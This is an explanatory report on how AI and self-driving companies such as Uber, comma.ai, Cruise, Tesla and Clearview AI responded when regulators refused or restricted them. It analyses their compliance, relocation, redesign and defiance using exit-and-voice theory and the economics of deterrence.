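# How AI developers have responded when regulators said no

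## What a regulatory refusal is and how a company can answer it

A regulatory refusal is a decision by a public authority that a particular company may not do, or must stop doing, a particular thing. A general law, such as California's requirement of a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads, is a rule rather than a refusal. The refusal came in December 2016, when the state's motor vehicle department revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because Uber had no permit. Since then, authorities in the United States and Europe have told AI companies to stop collecting photographs of faces, selling certain chips to China and running a chatbot in Italy. In June 2026, a US government order took two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Some companies obeyed promptly, while others argued, moved elsewhere or carried on.

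Their conduct also bears on frontier AI rules, a newer set of laws and official frameworks for developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a company-wide safety framework. In *What is California's AI safety law?*, Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and describes it as turning voluntary commitments into duties with penalties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories then give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

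Both laws depend heavily on the developer's cooperation. The company writes its own framework and knows far more than any official about whether its staff follow it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intent", while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators are least able to see the systems that a company uses only in-house. Such rules work if developers mostly obey them, and they are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The closest evidence is what AI companies did when an authority told them no. This evidence is imperfect because it includes companies very different from OpenAI, such as a small face-search firm, and requirements very different from safety frameworks, such as a permit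 for a gas turbine.

### The forms a refusal takes

Refusals differ in who has to act next. If a company needs a permit to operate vehicles on the road, it must wait until the authority agrees, and if the authority denies or revokes the permit, operating without it is plainly unlawful. A licence requirement works similarly for individual transactions. Under US export controls, which limit the supply of goods and technology to foreign countries, Nvidia may have to apply for a licence before it ships a given chip to China, and the government can grant the application, reject it or leave it undecided.

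An order to stop usually applies to a product the public already uses, because the authority needs time to find the problem and make its case. By then, the company has customers who will miss the service. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued such an order against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. Some authorities combine the order with a fine for past conduct, as Britain's did with the face-search company Clearview AI in 2022. The weakest form is an informal request, such as the US request in 2026 that OpenAI delay its model GPT-5.6. A request isn't binding, so strictly speaking it isn't a refusal, but it belongs in this group because a company deciding whether to decline has to guess how the authority will respond.

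Regulators often hold back their heavier sanctions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators' enforcement policies commonly state or imply that a firm which followed official guidance need only correct a failure going forward. Regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. The paper argues that, in practice, the law then demands something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but looser than an absolute duty. A company that receives its first refusal can therefore often expect a chance to fix the product before it pays anything, which gives it a reason to talk to the regulator but also means it has little to lose by delaying.

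### Eight responses

| Response | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Does what the authority demands, often under protest | Anthropic took two Claude models offline after the US order of June 2026 |
| Negotiate | Offers changes in return for permission | OpenAI agreed on changes with the Garante, and ChatGPT returned to Italy within a month |
| Withdraw | Gives up the product or the market | comma.ai cancelled its driver-assistance kit in 2016 after a letter from the US road-safety regulator |
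| Relocate | Carries on the same activity somewhere else | Uber moved its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona |
| Redesign or reclassify | Changes the product, or its legal description, so that the rule no longer catches it | Nvidia made less powerful chips for China to fit under US export limits |
| Contest jurisdiction | Denies that the authority has any power over it | The Chinese developer DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it |
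| Ignore | Carries on regardless | Clearview AI did not carry out a French order to delete data, and the regulator penalised it again |
| Lobby or sue | Tries to change or strike down the rule itself | xAI sued California over its law on disclosing training data |

Companies combine these responses. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy while still offering it elsewhere, a step known as geo-blocking, and negotiated with the regulator at the same time. Uber first argued that its cars did not count as autonomous under California law, and moved them out of the state only after the state acted.

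Redesign is the hardest response to judge from outside. A company may remove what the authority objected to, which is compliance, or it may change only what the rule measures and keep most of what the rule was meant to stop, which is creative compliance. A chip that stays just below a legal limit on speed could be either, depending on what the limit was for. Regulatory arbitrage is a broader term for moving an activity to a place where a rule does not apply or recasting it in a form the rule does not cover.

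None of this has to involve bad faith. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulators too often see companies as passive recipients of rules. As obligations grow, firms have reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of the harm, shift functions across borders or between organisations, and pass risk to downstream users and businesses. The paper calls these responses "rational adaptations" under competition. Differences between legal systems give firms room to respond this way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

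### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman divided the reactions of discontented customers and members into exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and complaining in the hope of improving matters. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) applied these categories to governments and to the people and capital under them. Among the eight responses, withdrawal and relocation are forms of exit, while negotiation, lobbying and lawsuits are forms of voice. Ignoring an order is neither, because the company stays without trying to persuade anyone.

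Hirschman traced the politics of exit to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a paper instrument that let merchants move wealth abroad unseen, because it forced rulers to govern more wisely. Adam Smith observed that the owner of movable capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and will leave a country that harasses him with taxes. Hirschman took a less favorable view of exit in the twentieth century, when capital often fled governments that planned fairer taxes or social reform, and the threat of flight made reform harder. Since the power to leave can restrain an arbitrary ruler or block a reasonable rule, an observer can't tell from the exit alone which has happened.

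He also argues that owners of capital in the largest countries feel they have nowhere else to go, so they try to shape public opinion and policy. If AI companies behave the same way, they should leave small markets, or threaten to, and fight or bargain in big ones. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of the UK's approach to AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the country if it imposes rules on frontier AI that they do not already follow elsewhere. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses "regulatory flight" to describe organisations declining to develop a technology in stricter regions.

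The analogy is loose in one respect, since a factory owner who leaves a country gives up the factory, while a software company can geo-block the country in an afternoon and return as quickly. The software company loses little besides sales, and it can use its exit as an opening move in a negotiation. Hirschman expected easy exit to reduce the use of voice, but software companies may well use the two together.

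### Businesses that plan to change the law

Some companies plan for conflict with regulators from the start. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for running a business whose plan relies to a significant degree on getting the law changed. Uber, for example, entered cities where the law reserved taxi services for licence holders, and needed that law to change. Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly defends a business that is already legal. Carmakers lobbied against fuel-efficiency standards, but their business plans did not depend on repealing them.

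The 2016 draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* describes how such companies start trading in a legal grey area, or in plain breach of the law, and ask forgiveness later. They try to grow "too big to ban" before officials can react, then mobilize their customers politically. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a rule that Uber opposed, the company offered free rides to people who would attend a protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

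Two points in that account matter for AI. First, regulatory entrepreneurship describes a line of business rather than a whole company. Google's search engine was clearly legal while its self-driving cars needed new state laws, so a firm may accept the rules in one field and fight them in another. Second, the entrepreneur does not need the legislature to act, because a credible promise by the regulator not to enforce the law is as useful as an amendment. Regulatory entrepreneurship also differs from regulatory arbitrage, in which a company changes the form of what it does without trying to change the law.

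Pollman and Barry concede that the boundary is a matter of degree, which makes the idea easy to abuse. Nearly every large company lobbies after a refusal, so showing that a company was a regulatory entrepreneur requires evidence from before the refusal that its plan depended on a change in the law.

### When defiance pays

The economic theory of law enforcement supplies a stricter test. Its roots lie in Jeremy Bentham's work of 1789, and Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave it a formal shape. In the version of Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a person commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. For a company facing a refusal, other losses matter as well, so a purely calculating firm complies when

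G < p × (F + L)

G is what the company gains by defying the authority, p is the chance that the sanction takes effect, F is the fine, and L is the total of other losses from the sanction, such as a ban, a lost contract or the departure of investors.

The probability p can be low even when the authority is determined. For a sanction to take effect, the authority must notice the breach, decide to act, win any appeal and collect the money. If each step has a 70% chance of success, all four succeed only about 24% of the time.

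A large fine can deter less than a smaller one if it is unlikely to be collected. Suppose a face-search company earns $3 million from users in each of two countries, and would lose that income in either country by obeying an order to stop. The first country's fine for disobedience is $20 million, but the company has no office, staff or bank account there, and its home courts are unlikely to enforce a foreign penalty. The company puts the chance of ever paying at 5%, so it expects disobedience to cost $1 million and ignores the order. The second country's fine is only $4 million, but the company keeps money in a local bank and puts the chance of paying at 90%. It expects disobedience to cost $3.6 million there, so it obeys. To change the company's decision, the first country would have to raise either the fine above $60 million or the chance of collection above 15%.

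Other losses can raise the expected cost of disobeying. If the sanction in the first country would also cost the company $50 million in business elsewhere, the expected cost rises to 5% of $70 million, or $3.5 million, and obeying becomes cheaper. This calculation is simplified because it applies the same probability to both kinds of loss. In practice, the order itself may scare off an investor years before any fine is collected, or even if none ever is.

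A fine can also fail to deter because the offender can't pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and so will take too little care. Raising the penalty above what the offender owns adds no deterrence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof in this sense if they caused a catastrophe. They can easily pay ordinary fines, however. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and the large developers it covers have annual revenues above $500 million, so the top fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is also still unclear what counts as a violation.

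Penalties vary widely between laws. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares transparency duties in the EU AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with California's training-data law, under which the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The Californian penalty is trivial for a large developer unless a court counts thousands of violations.

Companies don't decide whether to comply by calculation alone, and the law discourages them from doing so. Pollman (2018), in *Corporate Disobedience*, notes that US corporate law allows companies to form only for lawful purposes and denies directors who knowingly break the law the deference that courts usually give to business decisions. How much this adds to L depends on where the company is incorporated. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) reports that Delaware does not let companies waive the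 duty to obey the law by contract, while Nevada and the Cayman Islands have in effect freed directors from any duty to watch for lawbreaking. Attitudes to risk also matter. Polinsky and Shavell show that a lower fine is enough to deter people who dislike risk, and a company about to seek new investors may fear a small chance of a ban more than the expected loss would justify.

### Which cases reach the public record

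The evidence for testing these ideas comes from nine cases or groups of cases, from Uber in 2016 to the US order of June 2026. Each has a public record of what the authority or the law demanded and what the company did next. Three of them (products withheld from Europe, the EU AI Act and California's AI laws) mainly concern general rules. They are included because frontier developers have so far met few outright refusals. Nvidia's chips and xAI's gas turbines are included because AI depends on hardware and electricity, which authorities can also refuse to allow.

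Such cases are not a fair sample, a problem legal scholars know from studying trials. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in the 1980s that the disputes that go to court are not a random or representative sample of all disputes, because some kinds settle more readily than others. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* finds that this holds under nearly all models of litigation and that a large body of evidence confirms it. However, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) examined New York records of both settlements and judgments and found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment. This may mean that selection matters little, though the paper grants that models with selection can also fit the data.

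The bias is probably worse for regulatory refusals, because no comparable register of quiet outcomes exists. Nobody files a statement when a company drops a feature after a call from an official. *To Build or Not to Build?* describes an even earlier stage, when worry about regulation stops a project before there is anything to refuse. Such compliance leaves almost no trace, while a company that defies a regulator makes the news, so the recorded cases very likely overstate how often companies resist.

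The cases also leave out companies that broke a rule unnoticed and so never received a refusal, which is a smaller error in the other direction. Because these companies and those that quietly obeyed are both missing, the nine cases cannot give a rate of compliance. They can show which responses were open to a company, what a company lost by choosing each one, and whether the authority had any way to enforce its decision.

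## Self-driving cars: Uber, comma.ai, Cruise and Tesla

A state decides which vehicles may use its public roads, so it can enforce a refusal within days against a company testing cars there. In December 2016, California got Uber's self-driving cars off the streets of San Francisco in one week. But it could not stop Uber from testing in Arizona, where one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018.

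### Uber's week in San Francisco

California had required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles since September 2014. The fee was $150, according to Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could issue a permit within 72 hours of receiving a complete application. Permit holders had to report crashes and disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. By December 2016, 20 companies held permits covering 130 cars.

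Uber knew about the permit requirement and chose not to apply. On 14 December it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with two employees in the front seats. In a letter that day to Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, the DMV's chief counsel called the service illegal and threatened to seek an injunction. He added that the launch would have been lawful if Uber had obtained a permit first. Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016) reprints the letter.

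Two days later, Levandowski told reporters that the cars would stay on the road (Fortune, 2016). The same day, two lawyers in the state attorney general's office told Uber to remove the cars immediately or face court action (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*).

Talks with the state continued until 21 December, when the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, saying it had issued them improperly because nothing marked the cars as test vehicles. The DMV's director still wanted Uber to apply. In a letter reproduced in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber’s driverless cars’ registrations* (2016), she offered a dedicated team and her own help to speed up approval. Uber declined and trucked the cars to Arizona the next morning. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been courting the company on social media. "California may not want you, but we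 do," he said in a statement quoted in Galvan's *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016). Uber said it remained committed to California and would keep working for better statewide rules.

The DMV's choice of sanction mattered because an injunction would have required the state to persuade a judge that Uber's cars met the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle, and the cars might have kept running in the meantime. Revoking the registrations relied on the same definition, but it took effect immediately and left Uber to go to court if it disagreed. The sanction was almost certain to have an effect, and Uber stopped without paying a fine.

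Uber's reason for resisting a $150 permit is less clear. Consumer Watchdog suspected that the company did not want the public to see its crash and disengagement data, and Uber did complain that such reports become public, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Events in San Francisco give the suspicion some support. On the first day of the service, a camera filmed one of the Volvos running a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but The New York Times reported in February 2017, partly from internal documents, that the car had been driving itself. Uber may also have objected on principle to asking permission, as it had in the taxi business. But this was a poor example of regulatory entrepreneurship, because Uber's plans did not depend on changing a rule that 20 other companies already obeyed.

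### Whether the cars were autonomous

Uber's cars needed a person to monitor them at all times, so Levandowski argued that they fell outside California's legal definition of autonomous technology. The law defined such technology by its capability to drive a car "without … active physical control or monitoring" by a person, in Levandowski's words, quoted in *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (Kokalitcheva, 2016). He compared Uber's cars to Teslas with the Autopilot feature, which anyone could drive without a testing permit.

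The argument is consistent with the definition read alone, but not with the rest of the regulation. California issues a permit specifically for testing with a person in the driver's seat. According to a later summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the permit requires that person to be physically controlling the car or actively monitoring it. If monitoring took a car outside the definition, no car that met this condition would need the permit, and the 20 companies that held permits would not have needed them.

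The dispute was therefore about the meaning of "capability". Levandowski took it to mean what the software could already do safely. On that reading, a prototype would become an autonomous vehicle only once it was good enough to drive alone, and a law about testing would not cover most of the cars that need testing. The DMV interpreted the word as what the technology was designed to do. The regulation supported the DMV, because it covered any car with the capability, whether or not the system was on, and excluded driver-assistance features that could not drive the car without a person's control or monitoring.

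Uber built its system to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance, including changing lanes, overtaking, turning and stopping at lights. The NTSB put the system's intended level at 4 on the industry's scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Uber's announcement also advertised "self-driving technology". Tesla's Autopilot was at Level 2, where the software can steer and control speed but the human is responsible for watching the road.

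The DMV had the better argument, although no court ever ruled on it. But if the law depends on what a system is meant to become, as the DMV held, the regulator has to rely partly on the developer's account of its own intentions, and two cars that behave alike on the road can fall under different rules. Tesla later benefited from this weakness.

### The crash in Tempe

Arizona required very little of Uber. A state transport official told CNNMoney that self-driving cars needed only the same registration as any other vehicle (*Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*). Governor Ducey's 2015 executive order required that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary, but it did not tell the transport department to ask for applications. Uber had been working on mapping with the University of Arizona since 2015. By early 2018, its centre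 in Tempe, next to Phoenix, had 40 test cars and 254 operators.

Uber also eventually complied in California. In March 2017, less than three months after leaving, it obtained a permit to test two cars, which it had previously refused to seek. It could have had the same permit in December without interrupting its tests.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to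 brake hard in an emergency only if braking could prevent the crash altogether, and otherwise relied on the operator to intervene.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She glanced at it 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the crash.

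Uber had weakened the other protections. During self-driving tests, it switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In simulations with Volvo's braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was still using two.

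Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Cameras recorded every operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had driven that route 73 times. It traced these failures to an "inadequate safety culture" and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor.

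Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Ducey suspended its right to test in Arizona a week later. The company let its California permit lapse at the end of March and closed the Tempe centre in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It had applied for a voluntary Pennsylvania permit. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Under a deal announced in December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit over to Aurora, a rival developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

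### What the move to Arizona contributed

The NTSB's evidence only partly supports the claim that Uber fled regulation and a woman died because of it.

California's permit would not have forced Uber to keep the second operator, because none of the conditions the NTSB lists for testing with a driver requires two people in the car. Those conditions also don't specify how the software should brake or require a company to check its video for operators using phones. Uber held a California permit throughout the year before the crash and could have sent out a car with a single operator there too. Pennsylvania did adopt a rule requiring either a second operator or one with enhanced training for tests above 25 mph, but only in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash.

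A California permit would still have brought some outside scrutiny. Companies had to test in controlled conditions first, train their operators and report each year how often the software or the driver ended self-driving. A bad report might have led the DMV to ask questions before March 2018. But the reporting might also have achieved little. The NTSB cites criticism that it gives developers a reason to let the software keep driving when it should hand over control. The NTSB also says no comprehensive study has measured which state rules make testing safer.

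Uber's move out of California seems to have removed one chance of catching the problems, because it let the company test on a large scale in a place where no official would review its safety plan. Uber itself made the decisions that led most directly to Herzberg's death, and it made at least one of them, removing the second operator, about nine months after leaving San Francisco. A company willing to launch without a cheap permit may also neglect its internal checks, in which case the departure from California and the crash have a common cause.

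Arizona's conduct fits Hirschman's account of how movable capital restrains governments. A state that attracts a company by promising light rules has a reason to keep them light. After the crash, Arizona suspended Uber but did not change its rules for testing with an operator, and in November 2019 the NTSB noted that other developers could still test there exactly as Uber had. xAI later made a move similar to Uber's, across a state line, with its gas turbines.

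### comma.ai's cancelled kit

Two months before Uber's launch in San Francisco, a much smaller company, comma.ai, gave up plans to sell a self-driving kit after a single letter from a regulator. The company, founded by the programmer George Hotz, had planned to charge $999 for the kit, called the comma one, which would add automated steering and speed control to certain ordinary cars. On 27 October 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, sent comma.ai a special order, a compulsory demand for information about how the kit worked, which cars it would fit and how the company had tested it. NHTSA also urged comma.ai to delay sales until it could ensure that the product was safe. The agency set a deadline of 10 November for answering the order and warned of penalties of up to $21,000 a day for failing to do so.

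Hotz cancelled the product the next day, writing on Twitter that he preferred building technology to dealing with regulators and lawyers. NHTSA had not banned the kit and might never have done so, but the expected cost of the process was enough to deter a company with a handful of staff. Large developers can absorb that cost, which is one reason a rule that only requires companies to provide information can still burden small companies more than large ones.

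The withdrawal lasted about a month. On 30 November, comma.ai released the driving software, now called openpilot, as free open-source code with no warranty, along with free designs for a device that people could build to run it. NHTSA's powers are strongest over companies that make and sell vehicles or equipment, but it now had to deal with published code and an unknown number of hobbyists. The agency's questions about testing were just as relevant, but no seller had to answer them before people used the software on the road.

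This was regulatory arbitrage in that comma.ai recast the product in a form that the regulator could not easily reach. It later returned to selling hardware, leaving customers to install openpilot. The evidence on safety does not show that the public was worse off. In 2020 the testing organisation Consumer Reports ranked the company's device first among the driver-assistance systems it had tried, ahead of those from General Motors and Tesla, partly because the device monitored whether the driver was paying attention. But if the software had been dangerous, regulators would have found the release just as hard to undo, because nobody can recall every copy of a program in the way that a state can revoke the registrations of 16 cars.

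### Cruise's account of a crash

Cruise went through the permit system that Uber had tried to avoid. By August 2023 it had permission to run a paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco at all hours. It later got into trouble for what it told the authorities after a crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

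Cruise employees met officials from the DMV and NHTSA the next day. They knew about the dragging and did not mention it. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

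On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Two days later, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars throughout the United States, including in states that had not told it to. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

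| Authority | Penalty | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | $112,500 (June 2024) | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million (September 2024) | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 (November 2024) | A false report to federal investigators, which Cruise admitted in an agreement that deferred prosecution |

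The fines total about $2.1 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $3.5 billion that General Motors lost on Cruise in 2023 alone. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer earn money from driverless rides or gather experience on the road while its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept expanding. In the earlier calculation, nearly all of the sanction falls under L, the losses other than the fine.

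General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and merged the rest of Cruise into its driver-assistance work. It cited the cost of building a taxi fleet and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason. Cruise had tried to recover by cooperating. It accepted the penalties, replaced its leaders and resumed tests with safety drivers in other states. By 4 March 2025, Cruise was no longer on the list of companies that California DMV (2025) allowed to test even with a driver.

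The case also shows how much a permit system depends on honest reports. The DMV had approved Cruise's cars in stages, but it could not know what one of them had done on a public street until it saw the rest of the video. An accurate account on 3 October might still have led to a suspension, since the software had behaved dangerously, but Cruise could then have fixed the technical fault without also having to regain officials' trust.

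### Tesla's driver-assistance label

Tesla is on the March 2025 list. In 2025, the DMV told ABC7 News (*Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*) that the company had held a California permit to test with a safety driver since 2014, but had applied for neither of the further permits it would need to run cars without one. CBT News reports that Tesla has recorded 562 miles of autonomous testing in California since 2016, and none since 2019. Waymo logged more than 13 million miles there between 2014 and 2023 and went through seven regulatory approvals before it could charge for driverless rides.

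Tesla avoided most of this process by classing its system as driver assistance. The software it sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability" can steer, brake and navigate city streets, but Tesla makes the human driver responsible at all times. In late 2020 its lawyers told the DMV that the city-streets feature would still be a Level 2 system in its final release. Very large numbers of customers could therefore use it on public roads without a testing permit or disengagement reports. Levandowski had tried the same argument for Uber. It worked better for Tesla because its drivers were customers in their own cars, and Tesla did not claim to the DMV that it was testing a driverless car.

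The DMV accepted that description and used it to challenge Tesla's advertising, arguing that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers if the cars could not drive themselves. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) reports that the department adopted the judge's findings that December but reduced the penalty. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before its dealer licence would be suspended.

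Tesla complied. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February 2026 that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. The remedy suited Tesla's business well enough. Electrek (2026) noted that Tesla had discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in January, which steered owners towards the supervised self-driving package, and had moved that package to a $99 monthly subscription in February.

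Tesla also filed a lawsuit on 13 February, four days before the DMV's announcement, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn “False Advertising” Ruling on Autopilot* (2026). *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order. Complying protected Tesla's sales, while the lawsuit challenged a finding that could help customers who sue over the same advertising. The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023 and the advertising they concern to May 2021, so Tesla had used the disputed names for more than four years before a deadline forced it to choose whether to comply.

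Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. Texas had barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017 and did not yet require a state permit like California's. Tesla had looked at the rules in advance and picked a place where it could begin, whereas Uber had moved after being ordered to stop. Two days before the launch, the governor of Texas signed a law requiring driverless operators to obtain state authorisation, but it took effect only later, so the advantage of Texas was partly due to timing.

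Since July 2025 Tesla has also run what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, under an ordinary permit for chauffeured cars. Human drivers use the supervised software (NDTV, *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*). The Public Utilities Commission told San Jose Inside that Tesla had neither received nor requested approval to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles (*Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*). In March 2026 a senior official at the commission confirmed to Electrek (2026) that the reporting rules for autonomous vehicles do not apply to the service, so the public does not get the detailed data on Tesla's cars that it gets on Waymo's.

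Because of this approach, Tesla cannot easily remove the drivers. Rules that the DMV approved in April 2026 require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary-sized driverless cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Tesla's 562 recorded miles are about 1% of the first requirement. The millions of miles that customers have driven with the supervised software may have improved it, but they do not count as permit testing.

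Tesla does apply for permits where the terms suit it. In August 2026 Nevada regulators approved its application to carry paying passengers in up to 5,000 fully autonomous cars around Las Vegas during the first year (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). Waymo received permission for up to 1,000. This suggests that Tesla has stayed out of California's driverless program because of what that program demands, rather than because it refuses to deal with regulators at all.

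A full set of permits also gives regulators closer control over a company. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Waymo then took its cars off freeways across the United States, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026), although the order applied only in California. The DMV could impose that limit because Waymo operates under a driverless permit that the department can restrict. Tesla's chauffeured service has no such permit, so the DMV would have to use a less targeted measure, such as suspending Tesla's dealer licence, as it threatened to do over the advertising.

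## Face-search companies: Clearview AI and PimEyes

California could stop Uber within a week because the cars were in San Francisco, but the data protection authorities that ruled against Clearview AI, a face-search company based in New York, had no comparable local operations to stop. EU authorities have fined Clearview nearly €96 million since 2022, and there is no public sign that it has paid any of it. In the United States, where people could sue it in its home courts, Clearview stopped selling to private companies and offered the plaintiffs almost a quarter of its value. PimEyes, a smaller company that sells face searches to the general public, changed owners and addresses several times while German regulators tried to question it.

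### How Clearview's search works

Clearview runs programs that copy photographs from public web pages. As the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) explains, the programs also copy the web address, any caption and, on social media, the profile's name and description. The company discards images without a face. An algorithm converts each remaining face into a vector, a list of numbers representing its features, and the database stores similar vectors close together. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system converts that face in the same way and returns the photographs with the closest vectors, with links to the pages they came from. These pages can reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

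The programs do not access password-protected pages. Many websites also publish a file with instructions for automated programs to stay out. Clearview's own general-purpose program follows these instructions, but some contractors that supply it with images do not. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems.

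Clearview's early customers included private companies such as Walmart and Bank of America. The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, and lawsuits and investigations followed in North America and Europe. Clearview now sells mainly to police and security agencies.

### The European decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it allow companies to use biometric data to identify people only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent, which Clearview had not sought. Fortune (2021) reported that noyb and other campaigners complained in May 2021 to the authorities in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK. All five ruled against the company, and the Dutch authority later did too.

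| Authority | Made public | Fine | Order | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Italy, delete it, and name an EU representative | No payment known |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Stop collecting UK residents' data and delete it | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece and delete it | No payment known |
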